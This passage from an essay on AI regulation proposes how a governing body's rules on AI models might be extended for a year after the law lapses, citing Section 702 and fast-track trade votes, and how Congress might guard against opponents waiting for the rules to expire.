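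A better arrangement would resemble the one that kept Section 702 going. Existing lines and refusals would stay in force for one more year, but the body would lose the power to add to them. Ministers would decide about new models during that year and answer to voters for those decisions. The original law would have to provide for the extra year in plain terms, so that developers knew they still had to comply. Otherwise somebody would challenge that obligation in court, as Grassley feared.

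The lines would still expire at the end of the year, so opponents could wait for them to lapse. Legislators could reduce that risk by promising in advance to hold a vote on renewal alone, with no bills on digital currencies or elections attached. Congress has used a similar procedure for trade agreements, which each chamber approved or rejected without amendments. But each chamber can change its own rules, so the promise would last only as long as a majority wanted to keep it.
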